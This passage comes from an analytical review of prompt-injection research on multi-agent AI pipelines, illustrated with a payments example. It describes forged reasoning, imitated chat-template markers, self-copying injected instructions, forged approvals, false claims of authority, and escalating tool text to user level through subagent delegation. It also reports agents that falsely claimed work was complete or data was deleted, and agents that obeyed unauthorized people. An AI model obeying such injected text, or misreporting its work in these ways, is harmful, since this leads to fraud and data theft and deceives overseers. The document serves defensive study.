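The assistant result may matter more for multi-agent pipelines. Ye and colleagues had each model write the assistant text that it later read. The same thing happens if the payments company runs its supervisor and researcher on one model, because the researcher's report arrives as a tool result but reads like the supervisor's own output. The supervisor may represent the report as something it wrote. The experiment did not test whether models trust such text more, but if they do, an honest report could gain authority without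 any attacker.

Position seems to affect the system role score much as style affects the scores for other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% on the system role, while a correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues also used the balance of system and user scores to predict in which of 160 *Control Illusion* conflicts the model would follow the user's instruction. Given one conflict where the model followed the user and one where it followed the system message, the prediction would rank them correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction from length alone. The position results fit the strong position effects in WhoWins, although the developer role also had its own effect on gpt-oss there.

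### Forged reasoning

Reasoning may be the most valuable role to imitate, because models learn to act on conclusions they have already reached. Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. For each harmful request, a second model wrote a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed. The researchers sent the request and the passage together in a single user message and did not adjust the attack after a failure.

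The experiment used the 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark on six OpenAI models. Without the forgery, 0 to 4% of requests succeeded. With it, the average across the six models was about 60%, with more than 80% succeeding on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and 17 to 52% on three GPT-5 models.

A second experiment is closer to the payments pipeline. An agent with access to a command line and a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. The experiment used 100 pages with the command alone and 100 with forged reasoning added. An attempt to send the file counted as a success even if the upload failed. The command alone succeeded in 0 to 2% of cases on most models, but in 26% on gpt-oss-20b. With forged reasoning, the rate was 56 to 70% on every model.

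The quality of the forgeries' arguments made little difference to their success. When Ye and colleagues replaced the justifications with absurd ones, for example that the request was fine because the user was wearing a green shirt, the forgeries succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications.

The style made a large difference. A second model rewrote each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Partial rewrites had intermediate effects:

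| What the rewrite changed | CoTness of the forgery | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 79% | 61% |
| Pronouns such as "we" | 75% | 58% |
| One characteristic two-word phrase | 65% | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary syntax | 42% | 26% |
| All of the style | 20% | 10% |

Ye and colleagues describe these as results for gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% in the top row matches their average over six models, and elsewhere they report more than 80% for gpt-oss-20b. The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. Even so, a 19-point drop from changing one two-word phrase is hard to explain if the model was relying on the label or weighing the argument.

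### Imitated chat turns

The attack in *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) imitates the chat template instead of a writing style. It places text resembling the markers that end one turn and begin another inside a tool result. The injected instruction then appears to be in its own system or user turn, although the harness delivered all of it as tool output.

On six open-weight models, adding imitated template markers to an injected instruction raised average attack success from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent, two benchmarks for agents that use tools. A version with a whole invented conversation reached 52% on InjecAgent. Success depended on how closely the markers matched the target model's own template. On AgentDojo, Qwen 3 followed the injected instruction 55% of the time when the markers were its own, 47% when they came from the most similar of the other templates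 and 19% when they came from the least similar. It followed plain-text instructions 17.5% of the time, and the rate was the same when the markers looked right to a human reader but used different character codes.

These results could come from a software failure or from role confusion in the model. The software that prepares a model's input should break a typed marker into ordinary characters, as Ye and colleagues say Claude's provider does. If it doesn't, the model receives a genuine control marker. If it does and the model still treats the text as a new turn, the model is responding to the text's resemblance to a real turn, which is role confusion. The success of other models' templates suggests that resemblance plays a part, but some templates share markers, so Chang and colleagues do not fully separate the two failures. A developer can fix the software failure in code, and should check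 for it before attributing the results to role confusion.

The reviewer in the payments pipeline has no tag of its own, so even a model that identified every tag correctly could mistake an imitation for the real reviewer.

### Whether the confusion causes the obedience

Besides the forgery experiments, Ye and colleagues compared the probe's scores with the outcomes of ordinary injections. They placed the same command, to send out a file of secrets, in 212 different contexts. Some presented the command as coming from a user or a tool, some imitated another model's chat format, and some gave no hint of a role. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. They measured Userness only on the command's words, before the model began its reply.

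Ye and colleagues used a logistic regression to control for the role each text claimed, because text that claims to come from a user might be more persuasive whatever its effect on the probe. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so a ten-point increase in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. But gpt-oss-20b was the only model that often obeyed plain injections, so the range from 2% to 70% may not be typical.

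This result is a correlation. The experiment of removing a forgery's style shows that style causes obedience and changes CoTness. It does not show that style causes obedience *by* changing CoTness, because the rewrite could have affected the two separately. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to reason about written safety policies before answering, so text in that style might trigger a learned habit of acting on a policy's verdict, even if the model has made no mistake about who wrote it.

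A better test changes the hidden states directly while keeping the text the same. Russinovich (2026) did this in *CounterSteer* while developing a defence at Microsoft. He shifted a model's hidden states along the direction that separates user text from tool text. This changed how often attacks succeeded on gpt-oss-20b, but a shift of comparable size did not change the rate on Qwen3-30B. Shifting Qwen3-30B along a different direction, fitted to whether the model had followed an injection, did change it. Another direction in the study separated attacks from harmless text very well, but shifting along it left attack success at about 30%. An accurate probe can therefore measure something that doesn't affect whether the model follows an injection.

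Russinovich also compared injected text with the legitimate record beside it in the same tool result. On gpt-oss-20b, the injected text looked *more* like tool output than the record did in 96% of samples, which would be unexpected if the model had simply mistaken it for a user's message. Successful attacks still had higher Userness than failed ones at all 12 layers he examined. On Qwen3-30B, the injected text looked less like tool output than the record did, but Userness did not predict success. Role confusion therefore seems to be a cause of obedience to injected text in gpt-oss-20b, but the Qwen3-30B results are evidence against it as the general explanation.

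A model could also perceive a role correctly and still obey the text, most clearly when the user asks it to. If the employee tells the researcher to follow the instructions in the invoice, the researcher can correctly identify the invoice as their source and still carry them out. Russinovich counts 36 of the 180 attack cases in his AgentDojo test as delegation of this kind, and better role perception would not prevent any of them.

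Another attack leaves the agent's task alone and changes one value in it, such as the account number on a genuine payment. Russinovich found that the model usually quoted the injected sentence in its own reasoning and adopted it later. Probes on the injected text could not predict whether this would happen (0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but probes at the moment the model wrote the value could (0.82 to 0.90). By then the instruction was part of the model's real reasoning, so it did not need to imitate that reasoning. His defence, which alters only how the model reads tool results, failed on 13 of 18 samples when he searched for wordings that would get past it.

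There is also some evidence that models can register an attack and still carry it out. Russinovich tested a defence called AGRI, which checks for internal signs of an injection and inserts cautionary text at the start of the model's reasoning if it finds them. Against attacks adapted to it, AGRI often detected the injection and inserted the text, but the model carried out the attack anyway. This shows that detecting an injection doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse it, but it doesn't prove that the model "knew" about the attack, because a probe may read a signal that the model doesn't use.

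### Newer agents and known attacks

The forgery experiments used models from 2025, and newer models resist these attacks much better. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested forged reasoning and ChatInject on six coding agents, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5. There were 13 malicious objectives, and each method was allowed ten attempts. Neither attack achieved any objective on five of the agents. On the sixth, Gemini CLI, forged reasoning achieved four and ChatInject three. The agents often identified the text as a prompt injection, and the one built on Kimi 3 identified the fake chat markers as the method of attack.

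These two imitations, at least in their published forms, are therefore much less dangerous to current coding agents than the 2025 figures suggest. But an agent that names the attack may only be recognising it. He et al. did not measure hidden states, and they left the malicious code in plain view, so an agent could have refused because of what the code did. They also did not develop new imitations against these agents. The attacks failed on all 13 objectives, but a sample this small is compatible with success on up to about a fifth of similar objectives.

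Ye and colleagues accept that the leading proprietary models now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think the models do so by treating text that does not sound like their own thinking as suspect, which would be memorisation rather than perception. They offer no probe results for these models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot examine, so this remains an opinion. Other results from He and colleagues count against the idea that newer models ignore labels altogether. GPT-5.5 refused to start an attacker's server when the request came from a file, but another instance started it when the harness delivered the request as a user message.

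Ye and colleagues also argue that memorisation has a drawback even when it works. A model that cannot tell a user's request from an imitation has to treat both as suspect, and one that learns to discount text resembling reasoning may also discount its own. The argument is persuasive for requests that are harmless from one source and harmful from another. In the payments pipeline, a request to use a supplier's new account is routine if it comes from an employee who has checked it, but may be fraud if it comes from an invoice. The supervisor would block honest changes if it were trained to reject every such request, and would pay the attacker if it were trained to accept those that sound official.

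## Claims of approval and rank passed from one agent to another

Forged reasoning and fake chat markers work by imitating real ones, so a model that recognises the imitation can ignore them. When an instruction arrives through a supervisor agent, the executor has no imitation to detect, because the supervisor has restated the instruction and really did send the message.

Suppose the attacker falsely writes in the invoice that the supplier has moved to a new bank account and that the finance department has already approved the change. Each of the four agents shortens what it received, though none tries to deceive another.

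| Hand-off | How the claim reads | What has dropped out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice to researcher | The supplier states that its account has changed and that finance approved the change | Nothing |
| Researcher to supervisor | The account has changed, and finance approved the change | The supplier as the source of both claims |
| Supervisor to reviewer | Check this payment to the approved account | The fact that the account is new |
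| Supervisor to executor | Pay the approved account | Any sign that there was something to check |

The text is a statement about a document in the first row and a task in the last. Each step is reasonable summarising, since a phrase like "according to the invoice" looks like padding to a model told to be brief. The reviewer may not catch the change, because its job is to compare the proposed payment with the researcher's report, and the two agree. It can then issue a genuine approval of a fraudulent payment. The executor can't recover the source by reading more carefully, because the words that identified it are no longer in its input.

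### What a summary leaves out

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, measured this kind of loss using false records instead of commands. They wrote 180 short fictional facts, such as who designed a certain compact, and stored a record of each in a file store. They then added forged records that contradicted the genuine ones. Most of the forgeries had two signs that a careful reader could catch. They were dated earlier than the records they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

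In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Opus 5 either searched the files itself or had to delegate the search to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The most elaborate forgery combined a correction notice, a note signed by a senior archivist and several repetitions of the false claim. When Opus read the files, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs and adopted the false claim once. When Haiku read them, it mentioned the problem in its summary in only 96 of 180 runs, and Opus adopted the false claim in 75 of the 180.

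The missing warning seems to explain part of this increase. Opus gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 summaries that omitted the warning (64%), and after 21 of the 96 that kept it (22%). But nobody randomised what Haiku left out, so the runs in which it dropped the warning may have differed in other ways. With the archivist's note alone, Haiku dropped the warning even more often, but whether it did had no clear relation to the outcome. Even when the summary kept the warning, Opus was wrong far more often than when it read the same files directly, so a warning in a summary had less effect than the evidence.

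Delegating to an equally strong model did little damage. When Opus delegated to another copy of Opus, it adopted neither forgery in any of the 180 runs. Results were similar for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. There, the archivist's note succeeded in no runs when the stronger model read the files itself, in one when that model delegated to its equal, and in 44 when it delegated to a weaker model. Many companies would give the researcher's job to a cheap model, since it involves a lot of reading and no bank credentials, but doing so could weaken the supervisor's judgement as well as the researcher's.

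However, Wang and Mannby go too far in concluding that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. Haiku alone adopted the elaborate forgery in 136 runs, so the combined system did much better than its weaker member. Opus, the stronger model, also had a near-perfect record only on forgeries it could catch. A plain correction notice fooled it in 31 of 180 runs without any delegation, and in 175 when Wang and Mannby removed the two signs.

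Explicit instructions addressed to automated readers failed in every setting where Wang and Mannby tried them. An attacker who writes invoices may therefore do better with a false statement than with an order, because the statement contains no demand for an agent to refuse. If the supervisor accepts the statement as true, it will issue an order based on it.

### Four false grounds for obeying a message

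The bank-account example combines an outsider's instruction with a claim that someone has approved it. Experiments often mix such claims too, but exposing each one requires a different record.

| What passes between agents | In the payments pipeline | Record that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A copied instruction | The researcher's report repeats an order from the invoice | The document in which the words first appeared |
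| A forged approval | A report states that the reviewer has approved the payment | The reviewer's own output |
| A false identity | A message claims to come from the finance director, or another program answers in the reviewer's place | The sender's login or credential |
| A false report of completion | The supervisor reads that the review is finished, although it never ran | The harness's log of model calls |

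Checking the sender's identity would not expose an instruction copied into the researcher's report, because the researcher did send the report. An approval based on false information would also go undetected if the only check were whether the reviewer ran.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A summarising agent will often drop an instruction it finds in a document, which gives later agents some accidental protection. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration of how an attacker can overcome this. Lee and Tiwari planted an instruction in an email, PDF or web page that the first agent in a chain would read. The instruction told that agent to abandon its task and repeat the whole text in its output, so that the next agent received it too. It also assigned jobs to the agents according to their roles and included a running note where they could collect data.

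In the data-theft version, the document reader passed the text to an agent with access to a database. That agent added the records to the note, and a coding agent then wrote a program to send them to the attacker. No single agent had the permissions for the whole theft. The attacker reached the database and the outside server through agents that never opened the document.

Lee and Tiwari compared this self-copying prompt with a simpler one that told the first agent to pass one order to the second, without copying itself further. They tested both on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in chains whose later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. When all agents could see the full message history, the self-copying version was about 14% more successful on GPT-4o and about three times as successful on GPT-3.5 for scams, malware links and manipulated content. For data theft, the simpler version did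 slightly better in longer chains, perhaps because copying the text made an already complicated job harder.

When agents received only part of the history from their predecessors, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often, which was not enough to stop it. The simpler version rarely got past two agents under this restriction. In the payments pipeline, an ordinary sentence in an invoice may therefore disappear at hand-off 4, while one that also tells agents to repeat it has a better chance of reaching the executor.

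A more capable agent can be harder to compromise and still do more harm once compromised. GPT-4o ignored the planted text more often than GPT-3.5 did, but when it complied, it copied the text more accurately and made fewer mistakes carrying out the attacker's tasks.

The instruction could also persist in memory. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, one of which carried the instruction at the start. Each agent rated its memories for importance and recalled the three that scored best on importance, relevance and recency. When the instruction also made agents overrate its importance, it reached every agent in a town of ten within about five turns, but without that manipulation it soon died out.

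Both models are now old. Explicit instructions failed in Wang and Mannby's tests, which suggests that current models would resist the simple forms of this attack. However, Wang and Mannby didn't test self-copying text, and pipelines often include a cheaper model.

### A ticket that recruited a second agent

ServiceNow sells software for managing support tickets, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find and call one another. Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, set up two of the standard agents for an administrator. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and change records.

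Costello then created a second user who could write tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As that user, he wrote a ticket whose description told the agent that, to finish the job, it had to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one, and that it could look for other agents if it couldn't do this itself. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it recruited the second, which made the copy. The low-privileged user could then read the restricted text in his own ticket.

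The ticket worked without any claim of rank or forged approval because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, here the administrator. This is the confused deputy problem with an extra hand-off. The agent that read the attacker's words lacked the tool to act on them, but it could ask an agent that had the tool, and that second agent received the request from inside the system. In other tests, Costello used the same method to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

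ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The default settings also grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them discover each other, often without the user realising it. Costello reports that ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that these behaviours were intended and updated the documentation. In its November coverage, The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI". Costello is the only source here for ServiceNow's position, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour. The case is a researcher's test, but it used a commercial product and its standard agents, and Costello describes the steps in enough detail for customers to check their own settings. He recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool.

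### Requests from a peer

Some models refuse a command when they find it in a document but carry it out when another agent asks. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They used three routes to send an agent with command-line access a command that would install software giving the attacker remote control of the computer.

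| Route of the command | Models that ran it at least once |
| --- | --- |
| In the user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| In a request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The percentages support this less strongly than they appear to, because a model counted as vulnerable if any one of six versions of the command worked. Most of the models failed whichever route the command took, so their results show little about trust in peers. The evidence comes mainly from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which resisted the hidden text in the document but complied with the other agent. Llama 4 also resisted the user's message.

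The most effective version of the command in a document succeeded on 14 of the 18 models, while the most effective version in a request from an agent succeeded on all 18. These counts come from one attempt per model and version, so they are weak evidence of how often any model would comply.

The system prompts were also deliberately minimal. Lupinacci and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had safeguards of their own, so they wrote little more than an instruction to complete tasks efficiently and securely. The prompt of the agent that received the request added that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. With that sentence, the developer authorized other agents to direct it, which Anthropic's constitution also allows. The models should therefore have refused because of what the command did, not because a peer sent it.

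The experiment therefore measures how much models from mid-2025 trust other agents by default. It doesn't test a boundary like the payments company's, where the executor's prompt limits what the supervisor may order and when. A prompt that listed the permitted operations might have produced a different result, though a model that runs obvious malware for any other agent is unlikely to enforce those limits reliably.

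How the harness delivers a message may also matter as much as who wrote it. In one of Wang and Mannby's controls, models adopted a forged report in 102 of 120 runs when it arrived as a subagent's tool result, but in only 18 of 39 when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. That message was additional information for the receiving agent, whereas in Lupinacci and colleagues' test the peer's message was the agent's task.

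### Forged verdicts and replaced agents

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested forged approvals in a pipeline with more checks than the payments company's. An orchestrator and a planner directed two researchers, an analyst and a coder. A reviewer and a critic then examined the work, and a summariser and a validator prepared the final answer. In each run, all ten agents used the same model, either GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The study included 1,080 attack runs across four kinds of attack.

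| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What counts as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected content | Text in a document that a researcher retrieves | The text passes at least two hand-offs without an objection | 0.61–0.72 |
| Forged verdicts | False plans and false verdicts from the reviewer and critic | The orchestrator commits to them without verification | 0.79–0.83 |
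| False completion | Signals through the planner that the work is done or certain | The agents follow less than half of the plan | 0.81–0.86 |
| Replaced agents | One or more false agents, up to two of the three working in parallel | Later agents accept and forward their output | 0.76–0.78 |

Only the injected content had to enter the pipeline by manipulating a model that read an outside document, so it is the only one of these attacks available to someone who just controls an invoice. In the replaced-agent attack, the attacker's program had already taken an agent's place when the run began, so the result measures the damage after a break-in, not the chance of one. The forged verdicts and completion signals worked only if the orchestrator accepted them, but they started inside channels it had reason to trust. In the payments pipeline, an attacker would first have to break into the harness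 or get the researcher to repeat a forged verdict.

Bappy and colleagues call injected content the most effective attack, although it had the lowest success rate in their results. They may have meant that it did the most damage, since it lowered the accuracy of the final answers furthest from the 0.80 measured without an attack. Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The paper gives the largest difference between models for injected content as 0.07, but its range of 0.61 to 0.72 implies 0.11. It also reports 1,080 runs on 20 tasks, but three versions of four attacks on three models would need 30 tasks to produce that many runs. The tests for success differ so much between attacks that ranking the attacks would mean little even if the figures were consistent.

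Once injected content or a false completion signal had succeeded, the pipeline recovered and produced a correct answer less than 10% of the time on every model. The highest recovery rate in the study was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with replaced agents. Injected content and forged verdicts typically passed through four to six hand-offs, in a pipeline that included a reviewer, a critic and a validator. These three agents ran on the same model as the agents they checked, so they may have had the same weaknesses. They also received messages that earlier agents had already accepted.

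From these results, Bappy and colleagues argue that vulnerability is a property of the pipeline's structure and not of the model. They define the success of an attack as the probability that a message violates a rule the pipeline fails to enforce, and point out that the formula contains no term for the model:

*S* = Pr[ *B*(*m*, *e*) = 0 ]

Here *m* is a message, *e* is the connection between two agents, and *B* equals 1 if the message respects the rule and 0 if it doesn't. But models write most of the messages, so changing the model changes the probability even though no symbol represents the model. The experiment also shows that the model matters, since GPT-5-mini was consistently less robust than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The narrower claim is sound, because a better model doesn't add a missing check, and nothing in this pipeline verified that a verdict came from the reviewer.

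### False rank and false identity

An attacker who can't forge a verdict can instead claim to speak for someone in authority. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news by adding a phrase to the user's request that attributed it to an administrator or another authority figure. Averaged over ten models, the agents took the harmful action 82% of the time when they passed control to each other freely, 80% when they took turns in a fixed order, and 78% under a central orchestrator.

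Kavathekar and colleagues attribute these rates to the models' deference to apparent authority, but they did not test matched requests without the false claim. The nearest comparison is their direct injection test, which added a malicious instruction to the user's request along with a tool for carrying it out. This attack succeeded about 68%, 79% and 82% of the time in the same three arrangements. The false rank may have helped where agents passed control freely, but there is little sign that it helped elsewhere. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, often complied with harmful requests regardless of who seemed to be asking. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them.

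The claim of rank was also in the user's message rather than in a message between agents. At the payments company, the equivalent would be an employee writing that the finance director wants a payment made at once. The same claim in an invoice would reach later agents only if the researcher's summary included it.

Live systems have similar problems with identity. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks with their own email accounts, file systems and access to Discord, while twenty researchers tried to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. Some complied with people who had no authority over them, and in one case study a person posed as an agent's owner. These are single cases from a deliberate search for failures, so they show that such failures occur but not how often. The paper also reports attempts that the agents resisted.

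Identity also matters when an orchestrator can choose among subagents. Its harness may list the name of the model behind each one, and the orchestrator has to decide which to consult and which to let act. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks around this choice for *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal, such as carrying out an instruction planted in a web page, while the other three served the user.

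Some tasks truthfully labeled whether each subagent's model was from the same family, or product line, as the orchestrator. Others reversed the labels. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The risky response determined the system's final action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed labels, a much smaller difference.

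Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels, but their worked examples apply truthful and false labels to different groups of subagents. In the family example, the truthful labels are for a mixed group and the reversed ones are for four copies of one model. Some of the increase could therefore come from the subagents rather than the labels. A language model also judged the outcomes, although its ratings agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

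Proving that the labels were genuine didn't solve the problem. In a further test with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, Mao and colleagues had the harness certify each subagent's identity. The end-of-task harm score rose under all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 under one, from 20.6 to 23.4 under another, and by only 0.2 points under the third. The researchers suggest that certification made the labels more persuasive without improving the advice. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across eight measures, though the harm score still rose slightly under two of the harnesses.

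A credential would not help in the bank-account example either, because the reviewer's verdict there is genuine.

### False reports that work is complete

A forged approval supplies a false result for a check, while a false report of completion leads the next agent to skip the check. If the skipped check is a payment review, for example, the reviewer never sees the payment and can't object to it.

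This also happens without an attacker. Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a public collection with errors marked by people, and found this pattern in 56 of them (38%). In one run, the agent planned at least six steps, but after its first search failed, it answered without carrying out steps two to six. In another, which they classified as a different kind of error, the agent credited its findings to an investigation by a search agent that it had never called. TRAIL had given all 147 runs perfect security scores. Part of the collection comes from a single agent working alone, so these figures aren't rates for hand-offs between agents. But in a pipeline, the next agent would receive the confident answer without the record that contradicts it.

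Shapira and colleagues saw agents report success when the computer's state showed otherwise. Some claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone.

In the payments pipeline, the bank's receipt goes only to the executor, and the supervisor learns of it from the executor's message. A false report that a payment has failed could lead the supervisor to order it again, and the company would pay twice. A false report that the review is complete is worse, because the payment then goes out before it has been reviewed.

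In Mao and colleagues' tests, risk spread much less often when the orchestrator corrected course early. Among tasks where all four subagents replied and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk still spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a system had completed a dangerous action, it undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

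## Software that gives text a higher role than it came with

Agents lose the source of a claim when they shorten one another's reports, and the harness can lose it even when the text stays the same, because it writes a new role label each time it builds a model's input. When the supervisor in the payments pipeline orders a payment, the harness may deliver that order to the executor as a user message, even though the account number in it came from an invoice. The executor correctly reads this as a user message asking for a payment, and the instruction hierarchy gives it good reason to comply.

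Software can give text a higher role than it came with, a failure He et al. call instruction privilege escalation. They trace it to context reconstruction, the step in which a harness carries existing text into a new model input but drops the record of where the text came from. Unlike role confusion, in which the model misjudges correctly labeled text, this failure makes the label wrong. Training a model to respect labels more strictly therefore doesn't help and may make it easier to misdirect.

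### Three levels and an origin

He and colleagues sort what a model reads into three levels of instruction privilege:

tool < user < system-effective

The tool level holds files, command output and other tool results. The user level holds user messages and any task that the harness presents as a user's request. The system-effective level holds system prompts, developer messages and the standing instructions of custom subagents. This top level contains several ranks, because text in it can constrain a user's task but can't necessarily override the harness's own core prompt.

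Every piece of content *c* has an origin level, P(*c*), which is the level at which it first enters the agent and which never changes. The harness also gives the content a level each time it builds a context. If Pₜ(*c*) is its level at step *t*, escalation has occurred when

Pₜ(*c*) > P(*c*)

If the harness delivers the supervisor's messages as user messages, the account number on the invoice takes this route:

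| Model input | How the account number arrives | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher, after hand-off 3 | In the invoice, as a tool result | Tool (its origin) |
| Supervisor, after hand-off 4 | In the researcher's report, as a tool result | Tool |
| Reviewer, after hand-off 5 | In the supervisor's request, as a user message | User |
| Executor, after hand-off 7 | In the supervisor's order, as a user message | User |

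The account number escalates at hand-off 5 and arrives at the user level again at hand-off 7. The definition requires neither an attacker nor harm, and a genuine account number escalates the same way as a fraudulent one, so escalation is routine in pipelines that delegate like this. It becomes a security failure when the receiving agent takes an action because of the text that it would have refused to take if the text had stayed at its original level.

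The user-level label is accurate for the supervisor's decision to pay, because under Anthropic's constitution the supervisor acts as the executor's operator or user. But the message has only one label, so the label also covers the account number, which the supervisor only copied and which shouldn't have user-level authority.

The definition also has two gaps. First, He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output. If the supervisor invents an account number, the number reaches the executor at the user level with no lower origin to compare it with. Second, they define a text's origin as its first presentation, whoever wrote it. If a harness automatically loads a file as a user message, a stranger's words in that file start at the user level and count as escalated only if they rise above it.

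*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition but also ranks the assistant role, which closes the first gap. The paper also tracks scope, meaning whether text lasts for one session, for one project or across all of a user's projects. A remark in an invoice gains scope if an agent saves it to a memory file that the agent reads in every later session, even if the remark's role stays the same.

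### Delegation, goals, schedules and installed agents

Delegation is one of several harness features that can give text a higher role than it had before. In each case, the harness takes text from an agent and later places it in a new context, in a role fixed by the feature regardless of where the text originated.

| Feature | What the harness does with the text | New level | Example in the payments pipeline |
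| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation | Gives it to a subagent as a task | User | The order to pay |
| Stored goal | Sends it again each turn until the agent finishes or gives up | User | "Clear all unpaid invoices", with details taken from one of them |
| Scheduled task | Sends it at a set time | User | A monthly payment to the account on an old invoice |
| Installed subagent | Loads it as the subagent's system prompt | System-effective | A reviewer whose instructions include a supplier's wording |

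Skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs, can give text a higher role at two levels. According to He and colleagues, the harness places a skill's description at the system-effective level and delivers its full text at the user level when the agent invokes the skill.

A delay makes the change harder to trace. When the monthly payment comes due, the invoice may no longer be in any agent's context, and the message looks like a new request from an employee. An installed subagent does more lasting damage because its instructions affect every later job the harness gives it.

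### Results on six coding agents

He and colleagues tested delegation on the same six coding agents that had mostly resisted forged reasoning and fake chat markers. The agents were setting up a harmless to-do application from a repository that contained an attacker's files. The attacker's 13 objectives included stealing a service key, deleting a database and opening remote access to the computer. All the attack text had to enter at the tool level.

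The baseline attacks left the attacker's instruction at the tool level. A poisoned instruction without those disguises, modelled on the earlier benchmark MCPTox, did slightly better than the disguised ones but still achieved none of the objectives on three of the six agents. In the main experiment, the attacker's files led the main agent to delegate the harmful step to a subagent, which received it as a user message. This attack achieved all 13 objectives on all six agents. It achieved all 13 again on the three agents that offer automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks actions.

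| Harness and model | Objectives achieved by the poisoned instruction at tool level | Success per attempt with delegation | Success after escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
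| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |
| Claude Code with review | 0 of 13 | 37.1% | 86.7% |
| Codex with review | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen Code with review | 0 of 13 | 59.1% | 100% |

A permission reviewer that is itself a model and reads the same relabelled history can inherit the error.

He and colleagues report a mean success rate of 97.3% for tool-to-user escalation, the average of the last column. This rate covers only attempts in which the harmful step had already reached a subagent as a user message, so it excludes those the main agent stopped. Multiplying the published averages by 13 gives about 204 attempts across the nine configurations. The harmful step reached a subagent in 122 of them, and the attack succeeded in 117, or about 57% of all attempts.

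Nearly all the resistance therefore came before the text was given a higher role. On Claude Code without review, the harmful step never reached a subagent in 28 of 41 attempts. In the other 13, the subagent carried it out. In one of the database runs, a Claude Code subagent ran the script, then warned that it had deleted the database and asked whether the user had intended this.

Most attempts could have failed even with a score of 13 out of 13, because one success in up to ten attempts was enough. That standard is reasonable for a public repository, where the attacker gets another attempt whenever somebody else's agent opens the files. In the payments pipeline, the attacker would have to send another invoice for each attempt, and somebody might notice.

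The 80.3% that He and colleagues report for tool-to-system escalation is the average success rate per attempt after the attacker had already gotten a malicious subagent installed. At that stage, a user made an ordinary request and the harness loaded the subagent's system prompt. Installation itself worked in 46.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the harness. On Claude Code with review, installation succeeded 46.2% of the time and the second stage 76.5%. If the stages are independent, one attempt at each would succeed at both about 35% of the time.

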